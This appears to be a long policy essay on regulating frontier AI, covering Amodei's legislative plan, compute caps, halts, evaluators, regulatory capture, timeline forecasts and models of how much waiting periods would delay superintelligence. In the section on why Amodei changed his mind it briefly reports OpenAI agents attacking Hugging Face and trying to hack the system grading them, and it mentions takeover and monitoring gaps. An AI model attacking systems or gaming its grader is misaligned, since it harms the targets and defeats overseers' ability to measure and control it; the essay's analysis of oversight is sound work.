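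The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice finished in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand people and organizations contributed. The experts didn't need to run a frontier lab to write the chapter on safety and security, which covers risk thresholds, model evaluations and incident reports. But they relied on comments from companies, which also had separate workshops with them. Campaigners against corporate lobbying called this privileged access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

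The code also suggests a shortage of qualified evaluators outside the companies. It calls for developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, but makes an exception for a company that searches for qualified ones and can't find any. More people could train as evaluators to fill that gap without having to build frontier models.

Legislators do ask insiders for help drafting legislation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said in December 2026 that Anthropic's staff had turned the company's framework into legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it. He also said that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he hadn't read the text.

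An earlier leak gives an idea of what such help can contain. Politico published a confidential draft bill from Anthropic in October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reaction. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and found it weaker. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI pointed out that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on state laws, whose wording was "not precise enough". The critics, who worked for advocacy groups, research groups and a newsletter, could find these problems without knowing how Claude works because the problems were in the legal design.

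### Amodei's plan for legislation

About six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a more demanding plan. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
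- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit, perhaps in the form of the waiting period, would prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement.
- A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The plan differs from the leaked draft on the points that had angered critics most.

| | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Amodei's plan, November 2026 |
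|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department has to convince a federal court that a foreseeable and imminent disaster would follow | The government can block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process |
| Evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department, with no licensing | They are government agencies or organizations that the government licenses |
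| State laws | Federal law overrides some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |

Amodei also wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes, and Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees. Lifland supports the plan's risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He expects decisions to block a model to involve disputed judgment calls however carefully Congress defines the process, but he prefers this to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

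### How much different rules require a regulator to know

The AI Futures Project disagrees more sharply with Amodei about the last element, the rule that would slow the industry down. Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project would limit the computing power companies use for AI research and development. A regulator would need very different knowledge to enforce the two rules.

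| Kind of rule | What the enforcer has to find out |
|---|---|
| Halt on large training runs | Where the large clusters of chips are, and whether anyone is training on them |
| Cap on computing for AI research | How a company divides its computing among research, customers and other uses, and whether it has hidden any |
| Waiting period for new models | Which model does which job inside the company |
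| Mandatory capability tests | What the model can do with its safeguards off |
| Safety case | Whether the developer's argument that a dangerous model won't cause harm is correct |

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects mainly that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects dangerous models to be approved, and also worries that regulators could favor some companies without being detected, since there would be no clear standard to check their decisions against.

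The builders' argument about expertise has a problem if the science of judging a safety case doesn't exist yet, because insiders can't give regulators knowledge they don't have. Builders can reply that the science is most likely to develop in labs, which is Anthropic's original argument that safety researchers need to work with the most capable systems. That may be right, but a safety-case law would still have to wait for the science or take effect without it.

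Westover also objects that Amodei's rule would apply only once a model looks dangerous. Slowing development may take longer than expected, and waiting leaves less time to negotiate with other countries. But Amodei's rule would let companies keep building safe models, while a cap slows useful and dangerous work alike. Anyone who thinks present models are far from dangerous has a reason to prefer Amodei's rule. Westover thinks the summer's incidents and the companies' weak security already show that developing AI at full speed isn't safe.

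A cap on research computing is simpler, but it still needs company records. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log the user, chip type and hours for every job on its chips. The company would then classify the jobs by whether they improve capabilities and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research and 19% to serve customers, and a cap would move much of the research share to other uses.

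The main difficulty in capping capability research is deciding which work counts. Larsen and Dean include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are hard to decide. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably have counted under that definition. The errors could also be large. If the cap were 15% of a company's computing and the company passed off another 10% as safety research, it would do two-thirds more capability research than the law allowed. To catch this, an auditor would need to be an experienced machine learning engineer with access to the company's code, research plans and other records, but wouldn't need to understand what happens inside the model.

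Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other rule needs the same records. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an inspector has to confirm that a new model isn't doing research on undisclosed chips, and that the company isn't bringing in research done by a model it has released to the public. A regulator therefore needs access under either a cap or a safety case, and the choice between them determines how much it has to judge once it has that access.

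### The knowledge needed for a halt

MIRI's proposal for a halt relies most heavily on facts an inspector can check from outside a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Several well-known models already exceed that limit, which is a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

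Enforcing a halt would take intelligence agencies, customs officers, chip experts, and inspectors with physical access to data centers. Governments already have people like this for nuclear weapons and export controls, and none of them would need to train a frontier model. Much of the work is unfinished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how governments could make sure that the chips they know about aren't being used to break a halt. These are mostly questions about hardware and institutions, which a nonprofit or a government agency can study.

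However, limiting computing power wouldn't be enough on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without any monitoring. The agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

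A research ban requires expertise, because somebody has to decide which papers and experiments are dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. Governments could also check that approved training runs use only methods from an approved list. Former lab researchers could write and update that list, and a lab that stopped building frontier AI could spare more researchers for this work than one that was still competing.

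### Testing a rival's models from outside

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example of a government team that has built technical skill without building frontier models. It hired researchers from leading labs and now designs some of the hardest tests of AI hacking. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute developed with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's own security experts. Unlike an earlier test network, the network had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in.

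*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the test network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs, and the security centre advised organizations to reassess their defenses now. A government was therefore able to discover an important capability in a company's models and warn the public about it.

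The institute still needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't do, and it has generally worked with companies by agreement. It hadn't yet run the test on other companies' frontier models, although it expects to. OpenAI has never been the standard example of a safety-focused lab, so its cooperation is evidence that governments can get this kind of access without a safety-focused lab. Anthropic's readiness to share models early may have helped make such access normal, but that benefit belongs in the discussion of norms.

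The tests measure what a model can do when nothing restrains it, which is enough to enforce a capability threshold. They can't establish whether a company's safeguards would hold, or whether the company would notice a model misbehaving on its internal network. In its October 2026 review, for example, METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring once its researchers had deep access.

Laws can require deep access. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. Karpf argues that bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, works only because governments require it, and that evaluators who are there only at a company's invitation will be much weaker. Pay is also a difficulty. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff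 will eventually apply to join them, but matching those salaries would probably require money from the industry's own funders.

Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. The comparison is a good argument against letting companies choose and pay their own inspectors, but it applies equally whether or not a country has a safety-focused lab. Either way, the remedy is a law, public money and a regulator that can refuse approval. Whistleblowers also help, and SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Whistleblowers are most valuable at the least careful companies, where a safety-focused lab has no staff.

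### Getting a rule passed

A safety-focused builder probably helps regulation most when a legislature is deciding whether to pass a law, because its standing can offset its rivals' objections. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, for example. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years by the time SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory, so nobody could seriously claim that a company couldn't write one. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research could likewise show that a mandatory waiting period is workable.

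The labs' standing as AI builders has achieved less in Washington. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of each other on November 30. OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. Similar calls had begun eleven weeks earlier, but Congress had passed no new law since. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) had already reported in September that the companies' warnings were meeting political intransigence.

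Votes seem to matter more than expert testimony. If a lack of testimony were the obstacle, this much agreement among insiders should have largely removed it. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that they will probably be much more active on AI after an election that showed voters were unhappy about it. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the White House to veto whatever they pass. An AI company has little influence over either outcome, and its support could even hurt. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders are becoming a serious political liability.

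Insiders could still matter once politicians decide to act. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects the government to try to slow AI at some point, and warns that nobody has agreed on what that would involve. If no good proposal is ready, policymakers will turn to a flawed one. But the AI Futures Project and MIRI have written some of the most specific proposals, and neither builds frontier AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of options for domestic rules, in less than a week. They call the options tentative, and a bill would need far more work, but a shortage of people who understand the subject evidently isn't the main obstacle.

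### The capture objection

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because officials who depend on a company for information can gradually adopt its view of which problems matter and which solutions are realistic.

Research suggests that AI companies often start influencing policy before anyone drafts a rule. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a paper published in 2024. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules aimed at the wrong goals. Interviews can't measure how often companies succeed, but these suggest that a safety-focused lab could distort policy just by being the expert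 everyone consults.

Karpf applies the objection to Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere, but that the company has consistently asked for regulation that gives it an advantage, such as making everyone adopt tests it already uses. Karpf would rather see agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission use their existing powers aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. Karpf also accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. That accusation fits the November plan poorly, since Amodei wrote there that no one should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution" and asked for mandatory rules.

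David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He calls the November plan regulatory capture because large labs can absorb fixed compliance costs that startups can't. VandeHei and Allen report that he is especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses are building.

Whether Sacks is right depends on which companies a law covers. Amodei's principles are about frontier models, and a law with thresholds like SB 53's would exempt nearly every startup. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can also afford an audit. Sacks's charge would be stronger if Congress set a low threshold, which some safety advocates might want because they consider small downloadable models dangerous too. Even rules that exempt startups could protect the leading companies from the next company trying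 to reach the frontier.

Safety advocates worry that Anthropic will secure rules that are too weak, while Sacks worries that it will secure rules too burdensome for others. Both can point to the company's self-interest, but they can't both be right about the same rule. The risk of capture is easier to judge from the kind of rule than from the company's motives. A regulator that counts chips can detect a false report fairly easily. One that has to judge a safety case depends on the company for the evidence, the methods and often the vocabulary, so the rules for which insider expertise is most useful are also the easiest for insiders to capture.

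### Anthropic's record on laws that bind it

The usual reply to the capture objection is that some companies have supported rules that restrict them. Anthropic's record partly supports this reply. In July 2024 the company said it would support SB 1047 only if the legislature amended it. It wanted to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models and limit the state's power to act before a disaster occurred. The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain of this. The letter was more favorable than OpenAI's outright opposition, but it wasn't an endorsement, and Anthropic sent it after helping to weaken the bill.

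Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, about three weeks before Newsom signed it, and was the first major developer to do so. By then, legislators had dropped a requirement for outside audits, and most of what remained was close to what Anthropic already did voluntarily. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with billions in revenue. Karpf's description fits this case well, though the law also imposes duties that Anthropic cannot abandon as easily as it revised its scaling policy.

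In 2025 Amodei also publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI without putting a federal law in place of their rules. Much of the industry favored the attempt, so his opposition is better evidence of independence. But the leaked draft of October 2026 proposed overriding some state laws in exchange for federal ones.

Anthropic has usually been more willing to accept regulation than its rivals, and less willing than the advocacy groups that proposed the bills. A legislature choosing between OpenAI's position and Anthropic's is better off because Anthropic exists, but if it treats Anthropic's position as the strictest realistic option, it may pass a weaker law than it could have. Amodei's November plan goes much further than SB 53 and includes a government power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. Anthropic's response to the detailed wording of a bill with that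 power will be better evidence of its willingness to accept regulation than its support for a law that required little of it.

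## Timelines: how the time left changes the answer

A law that lets a government block a training run is useful only if it takes effect before a company starts the dangerous run. Most alternatives to building must also take effect before then, so the choice depends on how much time is left. People call this question "timelines", a word that covers at least three different lengths of time.

### Time until danger, takeoff speed and lead

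The time until dangerous capabilities is how long it will be before someone builds an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Takeoff speed is the pace of AI progress once AI does most AI research. A developer's lead is the number of months the next developer would need to catch up.

The time until dangerous capabilities arrive determines which laws, inspectors and safety techniques will be ready. Takeoff speed determines how much warning anyone gets, so a lab that plans to build now and stop later needs a slow takeoff. How long a careful lab can wait without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead.

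People can agree about one of these and disagree about another. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect human-level AI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. Takeoff speed usually means the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both terms hard to define and suggests a more concrete measure. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists. Governments can respond to problems as they appear if the answer is two, but probably not if it is fifty.

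A fast takeoff also makes a small lead more valuable. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. If AI made research five times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 15 months of progress at the old pace. A careful lab with that lead would have more influence over the outcome but would also lose more by waiting.

The time until danger needs a more exact definition. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between the dates when AI gains a particular ability, when it takes over AI research, when the point of no return passes, and when a takeover becomes visible. The point of no return matters most in deciding whether to build or abstain, because nothing an organization does afterward can change the outcome. Forecasters usually predict when AI will gain particular abilities, since those are easier to define, but the point of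 no return could come some time before or after that.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts and has changed them a lot within a year. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The new forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. They later raised this figure to 75%.

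The forecasts then became shorter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described only a slight further shortening.

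The largest change came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group member with the shortest timelines, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. If both forecasts are right, the takeoff from the first milestone to the second could last only months.

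The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which meant events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

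They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
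| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate of acceleration | February 2027 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but several of them rely on information from the same company. METR's figure is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to learn.

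That last limitation could matter a great deal. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. The first is knowing which small experiments will also work at large scale, which a lab can check quickly. The second is knowing whether a better test score reflects anything valuable in the real world, which is much harder to check. Whether AI will improve at both equally fast is disputed. If it does, the model has Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving in June 2027. If it improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast, the date moves 20 months later, to February 2029.

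Other forecasters also disagree. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In September, before METR's assessment appeared, Naam (2026) took the skeptical side of the debate over recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

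The recent record of AI predictions is a reason not to dismiss short forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. But the AI Futures Project moved its dates later by years in December and earlier by more than a year in November, so an organization shouldn't choose a strategy that works for only one date.

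### Why a short wait favors building

If dangerous systems arrive in 2027, companies that already have the chips, staff and models will probably build them. A new regulator would have to hire experts and write its rules before it could inspect anything. Legislatures often set deadlines for this work, but between 1995 and 2014, US federal agencies missed more than half of the deadlines Congress gave them. A researcher who leaves a lab to start an institute could spend most of the remaining time raising money.

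If little time is left, what happens inside the leading labs matters more than what anyone can set up outside them. Their employees can improve monitoring next week, and their leaders can delay a training run without waiting for Congress. A safety-focused lab that is already ahead is also more likely to decide the outcome than it would be if rivals had eight years to overtake it.

This is a better argument for staying at the frontier than for entering it. A new safety-focused company that needed three years to catch up would also arrive too late, and it would spend those years drawing talent and money into frontier development with little chance that its own system would be the one that matters. An organization founded in 2026 that expects two-year timelines therefore has little reason to build, even if Anthropic has a good reason to stay.

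### Why a short wait favors abstaining

A short timeline also makes acceleration more harmful. If a lab's presence brings dangerous systems forward by two months, it removes a twelfth of the remaining time when those systems are two years away, but only a forty-eighth when they are eight years away. The lost months may also be unusually valuable, because researchers would have had more advanced models to study by then.

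Safety research might not finish in time either. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well. If they are right, the safety gap would be small.

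Short timelines could also shrink a lab's lead. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A lab that wins the race before its security is ready could lose what it built to a competitor it hoped to beat. Stopping, by contrast, is one of the few things a lab can do without years of preparation.

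### A law that takes three years

A new law on frontier AI might take about three years, since the European Union's AI Act took a little over three to go from proposal to law in force. If dangerous systems arrive in two years, that law would come a year too late to prevent harm from them, but if they arrive in eight, regulators would have had five years to enforce it and correct its mistakes.

Now suppose that the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Only an organization that abstains can campaign for the law from outside, and its campaign raises the law's chance of passing by 20 points. An organization that builds has a one-in-five chance of deciding the outcome, with a safety gap of 15 points, so its carefulness lowers the risk by 3 points. Finally, suppose that each month of acceleration adds 1 point of risk when two years are left and a quarter of a point when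 eight are left. All of these numbers are invented, and the example leaves out norms and any help the lab could give regulators as an insider.

| Effect of building, in percentage points of risk removed | Arrival in two years | Arrival in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gap | +3 | +3 |
| Two months of acceleration | −2 | −0.5 |
| Outside campaign for the law, which the lab gives up | 0 | −2 |
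| **Total** | **+1** | **+0.5** |
| Total with four months of acceleration instead | −1 | 0 |

With two months of acceleration, building looks better if the wait is short than if it is long, mainly because the outside campaign would have achieved nothing in a short wait. With four months, building is harmful if the wait is short and makes no difference if it is long. At about 2.7 months of acceleration, the result is the same for both waits. So someone who says "timelines are short, therefore build" also assumes that the lab doesn't speed up the field much.

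Acceleration is most harmful when dangerous systems would otherwise arrive just after a protection, such as a law, takes effect. Suppose a law will take effect in three years and dangerous systems would arrive one month later. If a lab brought their arrival forward by two months, the law would come a month too late.

Nobody knows which of these timelines is right. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, but also if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. An abstainer makes the first mistake if it puts everything into a five-year campaign for a treaty, and a builder makes the second if it commits itself to years of rising spending because it expects to win within 18 months.

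### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023 and called for it in September 2026. He still thinks the earlier proposals made little sense, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He says today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI can go wrong.

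Two developments changed Amodei's view of the pace. He says AI began advancing much faster around the summer of 2026, mostly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

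He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people would lose benefits.

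This is a reasonable account of why a month of alignment research is worth more in 2026 than in 2023. It also suggests that Anthropic's early acceleration did limited harm to that research. If the whole field moved forward by six months, the useful models and the danger both arrived six months earlier, so researchers had about as long to study the models.

Legislatures and new institutions had no such offsetting benefit, because they need time more than they need advanced models. Congress could have used an extra six months from 2023 to write a law, and governments could have used them to train evaluators and plan for a pause. Amodei's bacteria comparison applies to alignment experiments but not to this preparation.

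His argument also makes Anthropic's present acceleration look more harmful. Suppose a well-used extra year would lower the risk from 20% to 10%. Each month of that year would then lower it by nearly a percentage point, and a lab that brings dangerous systems forward by two months would add nearly two points. Amodei can answer that rivals would fill the gap if Anthropic stopped, or that its safety work removes more risk than this, but the added risk he has to justify is larger than it was in 2023.

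### Whether a year or two is enough

Lifland expects the research to take many more years even if AI speeds it up. A July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is a 12-year delay if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028.

Amodei and Lifland may be aiming for different levels of risk. An extra year could halve the risk, as Amodei hopes, and still leave far more than Lifland would accept. But in his November essay Amodei also wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough to achieve this, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Their main disagreement is about how hard the remaining research is, and working out how many months a policy would add can't settle that.

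If the world needs a decade to prepare, a lab with a lead of a few months can't provide it, however carefully it uses that lead. Abstaining can't provide it either unless it helps bring about an agreement. The AI Futures Project wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China is determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing. So even a group that wants an immediate pause has a fallback plan in which someone builds frontier AI.

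The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that AI companies should stop rather than merely slow down. He compares them to drivers in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who don't know where the edge is. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. The metaphor works well if the companies would learn little about the danger in the extra time. If research on current models clears some of the fog, as Amodei expects, slowing down is more useful than Häggström allows, though still more dangerous than stopping.

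### How much time the proposed delays would buy

Amodei's proposals would probably gain much less than a year. Lifland modeled three of them. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much waiting before using new models for research would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
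|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks (Lifland) | Its other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | The wait stays in place throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | The wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in models | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
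| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Research continues with models already in use | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Research continues with models already in use | 126 days for superintelligence |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of delaying the pretraining run (the long first stage of building a model), but the effect would be small anyway. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve their algorithms and train existing models further, and the run then benefits from what they learned in those six weeks.

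The waiting periods have modest effects for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The total delay is longer than the wait, probably because the company works with slightly older models at every stage of takeoff and the lost progress accumulates. Even so, 126 days is only about a third of one year and a sixth of two. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he wants.

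Häggström calculated that the 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of control and nothing progresses during the waits. He chose these assumptions to favor Amodei. The modeled delay is shorter because work continues during each wait.

A stricter rule would give more time. The AI Futures Project has discussed allowing AI to help with research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wait that starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor. During the wait, the developer can use the model only for safety testing but can keep training it. annawang also considered blocking further training, but thought developers would respond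 by submitting fewer versions for testing, and that better algorithms would accumulate and cause a jump in capabilities later.

Patel would start the 60-day clock only when a company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes the argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. Under this rule, Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models would also stop it from using them for capabilities research. But the rule would give a company in a hurry a reason to release a dangerous model sooner.

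The exact numbers of days are less reliable than the comparison between measures. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they don't independently confirm each other, and that modeling badly underestimated the acceleration of 2026. But the reason one delayed training run matters so little is easy to understand without a model and would hold under most assumptions about takeoff.

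None of these figures estimates what would happen if a lab left the frontier completely. A lab that delays one run keeps its researchers, chips and other experiments, whereas one that exits stops all of its capability research. We therefore can't infer that Anthropic's departure would gain hardly any time from the fact that a six-week delay gains two or three days. Gan's simplified race shows how much the effect could vary, since one lab's departure adds about ten months when three are racing and nothing when five are. A real estimate would also have to account for where the departing lab's staff and chips went.

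## Credibility: what independence and exit are worth

A lab that leaves the frontier might delay dangerous systems by only a few weeks, but leaving could still do a lot of good if it made governments believe a warning they had ignored. In the formula, this benefit belongs in $C$, the risk an organization removes from outside. The size of the benefit depends on how much more people would believe a lab that had quit than one that warns them and keeps building.

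### Knowing the facts and having no stake

A warning is more believable if the speaker knows the facts, and also if the speaker has nothing to gain from giving it. Builders tend to know the facts, while outsiders tend to have nothing to gain. A researcher who trains frontier models knows how quickly the newest one is improving and what went wrong in last week's tests, but usually owns shares in the company and wants to keep the job. A university scientist doesn't own shares in the company but doesn't have the test results either.

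Outsiders who ask for the facts don't always get them. In August 2026, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about the security incidents it had disclosed in July. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had answered without releasing the logs he requested. He could criticize the security errors that OpenAI's answer revealed, but he had no way to look for others.

It is hard to tell what an AI company gains from warning about its own product. Unlike tobacco companies, which denied for decades that cigarettes caused cancer, an AI company that calls its product deadly seems to be speaking against its interest. But according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), portraying AI as powerful and even dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising even though it scares consumers. Warnings may also help large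 companies get rules that their smaller rivals can't afford.

This ambiguity came up in an online discussion of whether Carlsmith and other Anthropic employees should own shares in the company. One participant suggested that a call for safety is more credible from someone who would lose money if the company followed it. Another replied that this might persuade colleagues, who own the same shares, but that the public can't tell what is good for the company and often assumes that talk of extinction helps it. The second participant thought that owning no shares is better for persuading the public.

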